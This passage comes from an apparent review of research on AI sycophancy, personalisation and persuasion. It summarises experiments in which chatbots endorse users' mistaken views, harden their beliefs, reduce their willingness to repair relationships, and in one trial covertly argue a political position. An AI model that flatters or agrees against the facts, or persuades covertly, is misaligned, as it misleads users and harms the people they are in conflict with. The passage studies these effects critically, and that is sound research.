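Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring instructions for 20 values that sound desirable, such as empathy and supportiveness. One instruction for "social harmony" was to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training on scores based on these instructions, a small Llama model inappropriately agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% after training with instructions that discouraged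 the same values. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

### Agreement with a known user

Including a user's profile in the prompt can make a model more agreeable without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit agreement with a particular fictional user. Placing that user's one-paragraph profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

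A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long stretch of unrelated science and maths questions slightly reduced agreement, so the effect didn't come simply from adding text. The effect weakened when a long conversation separated the profile from the message, which suggests that what a system retrieves from memory, and where that material goes in the prompt, can affect how readily the model corrects a user. How the user wrote also mattered. Without any profile, inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% when the message signalled that the user didn't want to hear disagreement, and 14.0% when it signalled openness to disagreement.

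In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) assessed a model's tone separately from its willingness to disagree. They asked nine models the same questions with and without a description of a fictional user, and had GPT-4o-mini compare each pair of answers. If the description made no difference, the personalised answer should have scored higher in about 50% of comparisons.

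The tone became warmer and more cautious when the model gave personal advice. The personalised answer was more emotionally validating than the general answer in 65.8% of comparisons and hedged more in 70.0%. But it accepted the user's framing of the problem more in only 26.8%, so it usually challenged the framing more than the general answer did. When people described a conflict in which other Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, the tone changed similarly, but acceptance of their framing and the assignment of blame did not change. In debates, where the model had to defend a position, the personalised reply was more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% of comparisons.

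Kelley and Riedl conclude that personalisation makes a model more independent as an adviser but less independent as a debating partner. The advice result may be less encouraging than it sounds, because they assigned the descriptions at random, so a user's description had no connection to his question. A model that attributed his problem to his personality would have challenged his framing, but only by guessing. The debate result is also ambiguous, because a model can become more open to another view without abandoning its own. Over ten rounds of argument, adding a description made the model change sides more often only when the opponent also worked invented personal experiences into the arguments.

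The two studies differ on whether a profile needs to be relevant to the question, probably because they measured different things. Almost any description of a person may make the model's tone warmer, but the model perhaps fails to correct a specific false claim only when the profile makes that claim seem more plausible or more important to the user.

Both studies used fictional users, which is a serious limitation, especially for long conversations. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. GPT-4o reproduced the overall ranking of the four models, but when it held its own conversations, it picked the same favourite as the real person only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model's next reply tended to become less so, the opposite of what happened with real people.

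### Whether preference tuning makes a model more persuasive

The PRISM-X participants said which answers they liked, but not whether the answers had changed their minds. The next section covers how agreeable answers affect beliefs and behaviour. Training on pairs of answers might also make a model better at arguing. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* tested this with 835 Americans.

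The researchers started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B altered to refuse fewer requests. They trained it on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it refusing to write persuasive texts, and then on examples of persuasive arguments. Finally, they trained it with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO. Each participant read texts on ten political issues and gave an opinion before and after each one. A participant's texts either all came from one of the three resulting versions or GPT-4, or were neutral.

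The version also trained on persuasive arguments changed opinions more than the version trained only on conspiracy websites (Cohen's d = 0.30). The preference stage added almost nothing (d = 0.03). GPT-4, which had the same personal information about readers, changed opinions no more than the neutral texts did, although its messages clearly changed opinions in several trials described earlier.

The result for the preference stage does not rule out that such training can increase persuasion. With about 175 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly lie between d = −0.18 and 0.24. The researchers also built the preference pairs from the same collection of arguments they used in the previous stage, so the model may have had little left to learn. They did not preregister the study. The effect of training also varied with people's initial opinions, which makes a single average harder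 to interpret.

The pairs were also unusual because the "preferred" argument was the one that had changed earlier readers' opinions more, not the one they had liked more. The study therefore tested preference tuning as a way to train for persuasion, and it can't show whether ordinary tuning on people's approval makes a chatbot more persuasive as a side effect. Selecting answers by predicted opinion change did increase persuasion in the much larger trial by Hackenburg and colleagues. To test the effect of tuning on approval, researchers would have to measure people's beliefs before and after they talk with a model tuned this way, and compare the change with that produced by the same model before tuning.

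## What do agreeable answers do to a user's beliefs and behaviour?

Suppose the user whose colleague took credit for his analysis tells a chatbot that he thinks she did it on purpose, and the chatbot agrees. He may come away more certain that it was deliberate, less inclined to ask for her side of the story, and more inclined to consult the chatbot next time. If the conversation caused these changes, it persuaded him, even though the chatbot only agreed with what he already believed.

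### Hardening a view

Most of the experiments described so far tested conversion, in which a model argues for a position and people move towards it. Agreement works by reinforcement, which makes a user's existing view more extreme or more certain, or keeps it from weakening.

Researchers can miss reinforcement if they look only at average opinion. If supporters of a policy move from 70 to 75 on a 0–100 scale after talking with an agreeable chatbot, and an equal number of opponents move from 30 to 25, the average stays at 50 but the groups are ten points further apart. Researchers therefore measure how far opinions are from the middle of the scale (extremity), or the gap between people who started on opposite sides. They also ask how certain people are, since someone can stay at 70 and become surer of that opinion.

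Reinforcement can have an effect even when a person's belief stays the same. Suppose our user is 80% sure of her guilt, but without the chat he would have calmed down overnight and dropped to 60%. If the chat keeps him at 80%, it has made a difference of 20 percentage points. Comparing his answers before and after the chat would show no change, so researchers need a control group to detect the effect.

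Agreement can make even someone who reasons well more certain. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain this as a problem of selective evidence. Our user might start out 60% sure that she acted on purpose, which means odds of 1.5 to 1, and the chatbot then points out three details that fit his suspicion. If he thinks each detail is twice as likely if she acted on purpose as if she made a mistake, his odds double three times, to 12 to 1, and he becomes 92% sure. But if the chatbot would have found three details to support whatever he believed, he should still be 60% sure. Even if he isn't vain or biased, he will make this error if he assumes that the chatbot picked its evidence without regard to his opinion.

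Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that a population of such reasoners gets no closer to the truth. People become surer of the idea they started with, whether it is right or wrong, and on average each idea stays as popular as before.

An experiment with 557 people tested this account using a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence, and received new sequences from GPT-5.1. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns little from 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, but 2-8-14 rules the guess out. When the sequences came from a random list, 29.5% of people found the rule. With GPT-5.1's ordinary behaviour, only 5.9% did, and their confidence rose about as much as it did with explicitly sycophantic instructions.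 Sequences chosen to contradict people's guesses led 14.1% to the rule, not significantly more than the 8.4% for sequences chosen to confirm them. The experiment therefore supports giving people evidence chosen independently of their guesses more clearly than it supports contradicting them.

Agreement may also remove a reason to reconsider. If the reply never mentions that his colleague may have thought he had agreed to let her present the work, he may not think of it himself. Agreement can make the chatbot seem more trustworthy too, which could increase its influence in later conversations. People like to think well of themselves, and *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people responded warmly to a computer's flattery even when they recognised it was insincere or inaccurate.

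### Quarrels, imagined and real

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiments, which concern disputes like our user's. The researchers first gave 11 language models 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. The researchers then ran three experiments, with 2,405 Americans in total, to test how such endorsement affects people.

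In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes taken from Reddit. They read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit users that it was wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and another to disapprove. Everyone then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version compared with the disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.

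| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the source's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the source's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
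| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on judgement were smaller in the live chats, perhaps because people know more about their own conflicts and have had time to form a view. Participants still rated themselves about 25% more in the right after talking with the sycophantic version, and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to these judgements, so the endorsement seems to have mattered more than the tone. Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which fits the idea that agreeing with users removes a reason for them to reconsider.

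The evidence on whether trust plays a part is more mixed. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. This raised trust in the source's integrity by 1.09 points, more than sycophancy did, but had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. General trust may therefore matter more for whether people come back than for how much a single answer influences them.

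### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on politics with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how they worked. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, another with a version instructed to validate their views, and a third with a version that questioned them. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

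Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the opposite. People who talked with an agreeable chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated two things that agreeable chatbots usually do together. Some versions gave facts supporting the participant's side, while others only offered validation. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain participants' views were, and validation for most of their enjoyment. This result fits Batista and Griffiths' argument that selective evidence hardens beliefs. It also means that a chatbot could harden someone's views without obvious flattery, by leaving out facts that support the other side.

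Participants judged the agreeable chatbots to be unbiased and the disagreeable ones to be highly biased, even though the agreeable ones had instructions to take their side, just as the disagreeable ones had instructions to oppose them. People have little reason to suspect an answer that confirms what they already believe. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view.

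### Agreement compared with what?

The experiments on quarrels compared endorsement with disapproval, so they can't show how much each contributed, and disapproval might account for the whole difference. Comparisons of matched with mismatched messages have the same limitation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

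Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. A second step removed any remaining validating language. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. In a longer trial with 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of a challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. They also didn't rate themselves more favourably against the average person, which differs from the findings on political conversations.

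These results suggest that agreeable and critical chatbots differ in their effects partly because criticism makes people less sure. They don't show that agreement is harmless. The neutral chatbot may also have reinforced people's views if they took a neutral answer as approval, and a person can feel more in the right without blaming the other side more.

A control group with no chatbot avoids this difficulty. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, most of them involving real money. In one, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. Any money sent would double, but it might get lost on the way. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either chose straight away or talked with a chatbot for a few minutes before choosing.

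The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning. Yet chatting with it narrowed the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, from about 1.03 without a chat. Of 249 experts asked to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

Conlon and Schwardmann favour the explanation that people learn from the chatbot's information while allowing for its tendency to agree. The hypothetical reasoner in Batista and Griffiths's account takes supporting evidence at face value, but a person who expects agreement gives it less weight. In addition, 38% of the considerations the chatbot raised went against the user's leaning. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning, the supporting share rose to 77%, and the gap between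 people narrowed by only 0.03 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Greater sycophancy therefore didn't leave people further apart than if they had received no advice, but it removed most of the correction that the ordinary chatbot had provided.

This may not hold for our user's quarrel with a colleague. In the money-sending task, the chatbot had all the relevant information, so even a slanted answer could include something useful that the participant had missed. In the quarrel, it has only the user's account, so it can't supply the colleague's reasons. People also have less pride at stake in an unfamiliar puzzle about $3 than in a quarrel.

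Conlon and Schwardmann also note that standard models had no effect on attitudes in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues. The hardening came from chatbots that researchers had told to validate people. A smaller experiment also suggests that challenge has an effect. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People changed their rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. But their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with an "objective" version told to put accuracy before agreement, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary model. That difference was significant in a direct comparison, though the evidence for a difference across all four versions was weaker.

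### Intentions, time and justified agreement

People who say they are willing to apologise may not do so. Cheng and colleagues came closest to measuring behaviour when they analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of the letters in the disapproving condition contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic one. Writing an apology takes more commitment than ticking a box, but the analysis didn't cover whether participants made up with anyone. Conlon and Schwardmann did observe real choices, though not about relationships.

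The quarrel and political experiments are also limited by timing, because people gave their ratings straight after one conversation. Our user might feel vindicated that evening but apologise for his tone a week later, after a friend tells him he overreacted. Or he might avoid the friend and ask the chatbot again. These experiments can't show which is more likely.

Researchers also have to establish that the agreement was unwarranted. If the colleague really did steal the analysis, a chatbot that says so is right, and the user should become more certain. In the imagined disputes, the standard was the verdict of Reddit users, who can be wrong and may share the norms of a particular group, although models also over-endorsed people when the researchers used other judges. The live chats had no such standard. In a 2025 preprint of the same project, Cheng, Lee and colleagues say they deliberately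 sought ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts. Some participants had presumably behaved reasonably, so the disapproving chatbot may have persuaded them to apologise unnecessarily.

Political attitudes raise the same problem, because greater certainty about gun control isn't an error in itself. Mistakes are easier to identify in tasks with correct answers, but results from those tasks differ. Most people who used ordinary GPT-5.1 in the number puzzle ended up with the wrong rule, while the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in Conlon and Schwardmann's objective tasks, such as estimating a tax bill. The chatbot could explain how to calculate the tax bill, whereas people in the puzzle depended on it to choose the evidence.

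### Why satisfied users can't reveal the harm

A company that asks users to rate its chatbot's answers could fail to notice that the answers mislead them. In the quarrel experiments, sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair their relationships, yet people rated those replies about 9–15% higher in quality.

Users judge an answer using the beliefs it has just reinforced. Once our user is convinced that his colleague acted on purpose, an answer that blames her looks accurate to him. To see what was wrong with it, he would need to hear her account or know what he would have thought after a different answer, and the chat gives him neither. She may also suffer much of the harm, such as an accusation or a lost friendship, but she isn't asked to rate the conversation.

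The ratings do reflect how the conversation felt. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and choose one to continue with. A majority (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Feeling understood is a benefit users can reasonably want, but it isn't evidence that the advice was sound.

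Naveed and Fain found that people can also mark an assistant down for qualities that make it reliable. On five-point scales, people rated the "objective" version 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary model. They had separately tested all the versions on factual questions while a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Yet people's ratings of the ordinary model and the most sycophantic version did not differ significantly.

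The participants never saw those factual tests, so this doesn't mean that they knowingly preferred wrong answers. The objective version may also have sounded colder, and people may have disliked that more than its disagreement. A developer who chose between the versions on ratings alone would still have rejected the most accurate one, and would have had no clear reason to prefer the ordinary model to one that gave in almost every time.

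Ratings are of some use against sycophancy, because people object to some of it. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, asked 877 people across three studies to read other people's conversations with chatbots and judge the replies. Readers associated enthusiasm with good qualities and fawning with bad ones, but had mixed reactions to uncritical agreement. In the experiment on decisions, participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one (by 0.07 points) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03 points). A company that follows its ratings might therefore remove the most blatant flattery but leave the uncritical agreement.

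People also like answers that are correct and helpful, so high ratings aren't a sign of harm either. To tell helpful answers from harmful ones, a developer would need a control group and a way to check users' beliefs and choices against something other than the users' own opinions.

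## What changes when people use a personalised model for days or weeks?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted one conversation or one message. If our user returns every evening to talk about his colleague, he gets used to the chatbot, and its tone has more time to affect him. If the chatbot has memory, it also has more information about him each time. Any of these could change how he treats its advice, so a trial that only gave people a personalised chatbot for a week wouldn't show which one mattered.

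### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial that isolates personalisation better than most. (It is separate from the experiment on manipulative chatbots in the first section, which Akbulut also led.) For five consecutive days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking with a chatbot about their relationships, on topics such as setting boundaries with somebody who drains their energy or planning a difficult conversation.

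The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The control version started afresh every day. The memory version received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, which the researchers updated after each session. Everyone had filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, politics, moral values, hobbies and recent life events, but only the survey version started with a summary of their answers. People rated both the memory version (d = 0.67) and the survey version (d = 0.79) as more personalised than the control.

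Akbulut and colleagues preregistered their main outcomes, recording in advance what they would test, and corrected those results for the number of tests. They did not correct their exploratory results, which include around thirty comparisons between a personalised version and the control. One or two of these would probably be statistically significant by chance even if personalisation had no effect. In the table, an asterisk marks a significant difference. The suggestions are counts out of ten, and everything else is in points on seven-point scales. For outcomes measured daily, the table gives the difference after the first conversation.

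| Outcome | Type of test | Memory compared with control | Survey compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | Preregistered | −0.05 | +0.11 |
| How intimate or deep the conversation felt | Preregistered | −0.11 | +0.01 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | Preregistered | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| Regret about sharing information | Preregistered | +0.08 | +0.14 |
| Comfort asking the chatbot for advice | Preregistered | −0.08 | −0.07 |
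| Comfort asking an expert, relative to the chatbot | Preregistered | Not significant | +0.30* |
| Willingness to act on the day's advice | Exploratory | −0.34* | −0.39* |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | Exploratory | +0.48* | +0.28 |

### Closeness, disclosure and paperclips

People rated how close they felt to the chatbot by choosing between pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day, or 0.6 points between the first conversation and the last, at similar rates in all three groups. Over the five days, closeness averaged 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 in the memory group and 4.22 in the survey-profile group. The margins of error suggest that neither kind of personalisation changed average closeness by more than about a third of a point. People also found the chatbot more competent and more useful over time, again at similar rates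 in all three groups.

Self-reported disclosure followed the same pattern. People felt their conversations became deeper each day, with no detectable difference between the groups, and a separate questionnaire on how much they had revealed over the week found no difference either. However, when a language model counted the opinions, feelings, experiences and personal facts in people's messages, the count rose faster in the memory group (p = 0.011), mainly for opinions and experiences. The week's average count was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. People may therefore tell a chatbot with memory a little more without feeling that they have been more open. That would give the chatbot more material for tailoring its next answer, but the trial didn't test whether this made it more persuasive.

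To measure over-reliance, the researchers asked people after the final conversation to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip and promised them ten cents for each physically possible one. An assistant offered 20 suggestions, half of them sensible, such as resetting a router, and half supposedly impossible, such as slicing bread. People who had used a personalised chatbot did not accept significantly more of the impossible ones. The test is flawed because some of the "impossible" uses do work. A magnetised paperclip, for instance, can serve as a compass needle.

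The memory group did accept about half a suggestion more from the sensible list (p = 0.027), but this result is uncorrected and chance could easily explain it. Everyone saw the same list, so the suggestions weren't tailored. If the effect is real, five days with a chatbot that remembered them would have made people more willing to take ideas from an assistant in general. But taking good suggestions and leaving bad ones hardly counts as over-reliance.

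### Did people recoil from being known?

The largest difference between the groups appeared on the first day, when people who talked with either personalised version were less inclined to act on its advice than people who talked with the non-personalised one, by between a third and two-fifths of a point. This result is also exploratory, but chance is a less likely explanation here than for the paperclip result (p = 0.003 for memory and below 0.001 for survey). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that reactance, the resistance that tailoring can provoke, may explain it. A chatbot that appears to know someone before they have built any rapport could seem intrusive.

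The memory version had no information about users on the first day until their first conversation ended, yet people resisted its advice almost as much as they resisted advice from the version with a full profile. The two groups differed by only 0.05 points, so the profile itself can have contributed only about that much to the resistance that day.

The two personalised versions shared a set of instructions, which said that "very few of your responses should be generic" and gave detailed rules for working in personal details without announcing them. A model that follows such rules without any information about the user may give advice that sounds oddly specific or presumptuous, though nobody has checked the conversations for this. The published instructions for the personalised versions also told the model to match the user's tone and avoid heightening emotions. The control instructions contain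 no such line, even though the paper says the researchers added guidance against emotional escalation to every version. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the different instructions may explain the first-day gap.

The results from later days don't fit the reactance account well either. The memory version learned more about people every day, so if being known put them off, its disadvantage might have grown. The disadvantage shrank slightly instead, though that could be chance. The survey version's disadvantage roughly halved by the fifth day. People may have got used to the personalised style, as Akbulut and colleagues suggest, or the chatbot's instructions may have suited the later topics better.

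In another exploratory result, people in all groups found it more acceptable to seek advice from chatbots by the end of the week, but acceptance rose less among those who had used a personalised version than in the control group. This suggests that something about the personalised advice was less welcome. None of these questions measured whether anyone followed the advice.

### Asking a friend instead

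Before and after the trial, people rated how comfortable they would be asking an acquaintance, a friend, an expert or a chatbot for advice on a personal matter. By the end, they were most comfortable with the chatbot. In the control group, adjusted comfort was 0.62 points lower for friends than for the chatbot, 0.66 lower for experts and 1.26 lower for acquaintances. According to Akbulut and colleagues, comfort with all three human advisers fell during the week in the control and memory groups, while comfort with friends and experts held steady in the survey group.

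This produced the only preregistered difference between groups that remained significant after correction. The gap in comfort between experts and the chatbot was 0.30 points more favourable to experts in the survey group than in the control group. Most of this came from greater comfort with experts (about 0.23 points) and the rest from slightly less comfort with the chatbot. The result for friends was similar, at 0.25 points, but fell just short of significance.

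Akbulut and colleagues propose that a chatbot drawing on survey data seems clearly like a machine, and so doesn't take the place of a human adviser, whereas one that recalls yesterday's conversation resembles a friend. But people who used the control chatbot, which remembered nothing from one day to the next, also became less comfortable with human advisers. If human-like continuity caused the decline, the control group should have shown little of it. The survey profile may have protected people in some other way, or the result may not replicate.

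It is also unclear how much the chatbot contributed to the decline in the other groups, because every group used one. Five days of thinking about boundaries, old hurts and difficult conversations might make anyone warier of asking an acquaintance for help. The question about chatbots also changed. Before the trial it was about chatbots in general, and after the trial it was about the one people had used.

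### Warmth and memory, varied separately

A personalised chatbot often sounds friendlier too, but the DeepMind trial did not vary friendliness. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied personalisation and friendliness separately in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In their trial, 2,028 British adults talked with a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to its internal calculations as it wrote. Its manner ranged from cold and formal to so warm that it joked, talked about itself, simulated emotions and claimed experiences of its own. Independently of warmth, half the participants had a model that remembered earlier conversations, and half discussed their emotional lives instead of British politics.

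Warmth had a much larger effect than memory. On scales from 0 to 100, people rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones, felt 10.3 points better understood by them, and were 6.0 points sadder when the week's conversations ended. Memory made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. It did make the model seem a little more like a friend than a tool (3.0 points, compared with 14.5 for warmth) and AI seem more conscious (4.5 points, compared with 11.0).

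These figures somewhat exaggerate how much larger warmth's effect is than memory's. Kirk and colleagues compared warm models with deliberately cold ones, much as some studies of tailoring compare matched messages with mismatched ones. But they compared models with memory to models that simply lacked it. Ordinary chatbots are already fairly warm, so few people would experience the full change from cold to warm in real life. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 sat at about 0.3 on a warmth scale from −1 to 1, and people's attachment peaked at 0.5.

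Warmth can also make a model seem more personalised. People clearly noticed when the model had memory: they gave it 83.6 out of 100 for seeming to recall earlier conversations, compared with 33.0 from people whose model had none. But even without memory, the warm versions were rated 13.2 points more personalised than the cold ones. Users who say that a chatbot "knows" them may therefore be responding partly to its warmth.

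Turning up the warmth dial also made the model more sycophantic. In separate tests, over a somewhat wider range than the trial used, sycophancy scores rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest. Some of the trial's apparent effects of warmth may therefore come from the model agreeing with users more.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested whether people rely more on an assistant's advice when its replies are fitted to their context or made warmer. In a single session, 407 people were given a fictional scenario where the assistant argued against an expert's recommendation. They relied on the assistant in every condition, and neither change detectably affected how much.

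### Three weeks of agreement, with no memory

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues helps to separate the effects of agreement from those of tone. Its sycophantic and neutral chatbots had the same style instructions but responded differently to people's views. Participants had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, and the researchers wiped the chat history after each one. Any effect on how well participants felt the chatbot understood them therefore did not depend on stored knowledge about them.

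Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood from the start than users of the neutral one, and the feeling grew faster. On a seven-point scale, users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot also came closer to treating the AI as equal to friends and family for personal advice, and they expressed stronger intentions to act on what it told them.

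Their satisfaction with real social contact was slightly lower (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. A statistical analysis linked the lower satisfaction to a narrowing gap between how well they felt understood by the AI and by humans. That fits the idea that easy agreement makes friends seem like hard work. In a separate experiment, a single sycophantic conversation made people expect that a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them (d = 0.18).

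This is relevant to the DeepMind trial, in which participants became less comfortable with human advisers. A chatbot that reliably sides with a user can compete with his friends even if it doesn't remember him. But the prompts in this trial favoured such an effect, because the researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as refusing to help somebody or neglecting sleep. Agreement would presumably matter less in conversations with little to disagree about.

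### What repetition adds

Across these trials, warmth and agreement affected people's feelings about a chatbot more clearly than memory did. The effect of repetition is harder to determine. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure drove most of the changes they saw, and the similar trends in all three groups do rule out personalisation as the main cause. But they didn't randomly assign anyone to fewer conversations. If everyone took the topics in the published order, the week began with an abstract question about healthy relationships and ended with old injuries and a difficult conversation, and that alone might have made later conversations feel deeper. Ibrahim and colleagues did include a group with no AI, but the effects described above come from comparisons with the neutral chatbot, so they reflect the effect of agreement rather than of using a chatbot at all.

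Repeated use can also have opposing effects. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth. People tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Over the same month, they became sadder about the conversations ending, and more so if their model was warm. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern.

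Some effects appeared only after repeated use. A month with a warm model raised people's belief that AI is actually conscious by 4.9 points compared with a cold one, and made them more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had just one conversation, and when asked the same questions about a month later, they showed no detectable effect of warmth on either measure. The researchers hadn't instructed the model to argue that AI is conscious. People seem to have inferred it because the model talked as if it had feelings.

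### Whether persuasion builds up

Feeling close to a chatbot could make a user easier to persuade over time, but neither the DeepMind trial nor the published results of Kirk and colleagues test this. Kirk and colleagues did ask people to discuss moral dilemmas and charitable donations with the model every week, but have kept those results for a separate paper.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the idea in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a general assistant and paid registered voters in three American states to use it for four weeks. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during that time. People who already used another AI could import a description of their preferences. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of the voters to groups for eight more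 weeks. In one group, the assistant quietly argued against the person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

After eight weeks, attitudes in that group had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single open conversation about basic income at the end of the study, which moved their attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much. The covert effect showed no sign of growing in the weekly surveys.

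The main obstacle was that the assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, yet the assistant mentioned the topic to only 60% of those it was supposed to persuade, and even that required news stories and suggested topics about the economy. People whose assistant argued in favour averaged three conversations that mentioned basic income, and those whose assistant argued against averaged fewer than two. If the whole effect came from people who saw a mention, it was still only about 0.06 standard deviations among them. A passing remark evidently persuades much less than a conversation about the issue, although the comparison favours the conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards.

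Everyone used the same kind of assistant, including any imported preferences, so the trial can't show whether personalisation helped. Its result also may not carry over to our user, who brings up his colleague every night and wants to know what the chatbot thinks. A company that wants to change people's minds about basic income has to wait for the subject to come up.

The Talk2AI project is closer to that situation. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) describe how 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with a language model about one topic, either climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety. The researchers told the models to point out fallacies in people's arguments. After each conversation, people rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how far the conversation had changed their opinion. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues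 (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, analysed the answers and found "longitudinal inertia", meaning that people's convictions stayed fairly stable from week to week.

Stable ratings are weak evidence that the conversations had no effect. People gave their first rating after the first conversation, so the ratings would not show any change during it. The study also had no comparison group without AI. Only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered remained in the final data, and those willing to complete four rounds of argument may be unusually sure of their opinions or unusually open to discussing them.

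### Beyond the fifth day

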